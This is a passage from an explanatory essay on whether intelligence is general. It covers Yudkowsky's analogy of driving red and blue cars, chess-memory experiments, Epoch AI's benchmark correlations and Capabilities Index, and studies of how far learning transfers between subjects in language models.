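Yudkowsky illustrates this with a proposal to make AI safe by building an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad things. He compares this to asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Both take the same skills, such as steering and judging distance, so an AI that can drive a blue car can also drive a red one. The designer would have to add something to stop it from driving red cars, and if that part failed, it could drive them again.

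He then imagines somebody who doesn't believe in "general car-driving intelligence". This person says that red and blue cars look quite different, and that a specialist in blue cars would surely be more efficient. He replies that driving a red car and driving a blue car share nearly all their subproblems, even if this isn't obvious to someone who doesn't know how driving works.

Nobody holds that view about cars. Yudkowsky also describes an absurd view at the other extreme, that an AI needs human-like generality to play noughts and crosses, when programs without it can play even Go at a superhuman level. Serious disagreements lie between these extremes, such as whether an AI could be a superhuman engineer while knowing little about human psychology, and whether an AI that only makes predictions could easily become one that acts on them.

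Yudkowsky thinks people tend to underestimate how much different tasks have in common. Sailing a ship and working metal both involve correcting one's movements, which depends partly on the same region of the brain, but an ancient Greek would have seen no connection between them. He argues that since learning about the brain has revealed such connections before, we should expect it to reveal more, and should already be a little more willing to believe they exist.

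But discoveries have gone the other way too. Many people once thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to play grandmaster chess, but it turned out to need a fast search and a decent way to score positions. We should expect some surprises in both directions.

### Evidence from people and AI models

Human skills often carry over to other tasks less than one might expect. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master was hardly better than the beginner. The master had learned the patterns of real games, and his memory for anything else hadn't noticeably improved.

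This supports LeCun's view of skills but is little evidence about learning. The master could still have learned to cook or speak Portuguese. Yudkowsky's claim depends on people having ways of learning that work in many subjects, even if a skill learned in one subject is useless in another.

AI models are easier to compare, because thousands of people test them on the same benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI found that models' scores on different benchmarks correlate well, even when the benchmarks cover different subjects. A model that does better than others at mathematics usually also does better at programming. Epoch uses this to combine dozens of benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, based on the formula

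score = σ( *α* × (*C* − *D*) ).

Here *C* is the model's overall ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula uses the same *C* for every benchmark a model takes, so it would fit badly if different abilities were only weakly correlated.

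However, a single number for overall ability doesn't capture every difference between models. In November 2025, Epoch's Greg Burnham looked for the largest remaining pattern and called it "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models tended to be better than their overall ability suggested at long tasks with software tools, and worse at mathematics and understanding images.

The correlations are also weaker evidence for general ability than they look. AI companies give each new model more computing power and more training in many subjects at once, so its scores would rise together even if learning one subject didn't help with another. Similarly, a school that gets more money may improve in both French and swimming, although learning French doesn't make anyone a better swimmer. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises a related objection to *g*, the statistical factor behind people's scores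 on different mental tests. It argues that *g* shows that human abilities are correlated, not that humans are able in every domain.

Large gaps between abilities also persist within a single model. In August 2025, general-purpose language models competed in a chess tournament on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science. The winner was OpenAI's o3, which could solve most of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest. Carlsen, who commentated on the final, estimated o3's chess rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Its skill at mathematics had not made it similarly strong at chess, though newer models may well play better.

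Experiments that change only the training are more informative. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues added computer code to the text on which they trained language models. The models became much better at programming, and learning to program also helped them modestly with reasoning problems in ordinary language, on which they did up to 8.2% better.

Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 reasoning models in 2025 and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much in other subjects. They then trained copies of one model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Copies rewarded for correct answers also improved in other subjects, while copies that imitated worked solutions often got worse at them. How much learning mathematics helps with other subjects therefore depends partly on how the agent learns.

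### What would favour each side

One way to measure the distance is to compare how much practice an agent needs in a new subject with and without its earlier learning:

saving = 1 − (practice needed with earlier learning) / (practice needed without it).

If a system that already knows physics needs 10,000 examples to learn chemistry and an otherwise identical beginner needs 100,000, the saving is 0.9. A saving of 0 means earlier learning didn't help, and a negative saving means it made the new subject harder to learn. Both sides should be willing to accept this measure, since Goldfeder and colleagues already want to judge systems by how fast they adapt.

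If learning earlier subjects greatly reduced the work needed to learn very different ones, that would favour Hassabis and Yudkowsky, especially if the reduction grew as systems became more capable. If each unfamiliar subject took almost as much work as the last, LeCun would be right about more than the word "general". His case would also be stronger if specialists kept beating general systems given the same resources, even when the general systems could build their own tools.

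Finding a subject that is new to the system is the hard part, because language models are trained on text about almost everything. A model that seems to learn chemistry quickly may only be reproducing its training data. Researchers could remove a whole subject from that data, or invent one, such as a game or a language with unfamiliar rules. An invented subject is easier to keep out of the data, but its human inventors may unintentionally build in patterns that people and their machines already find easy.
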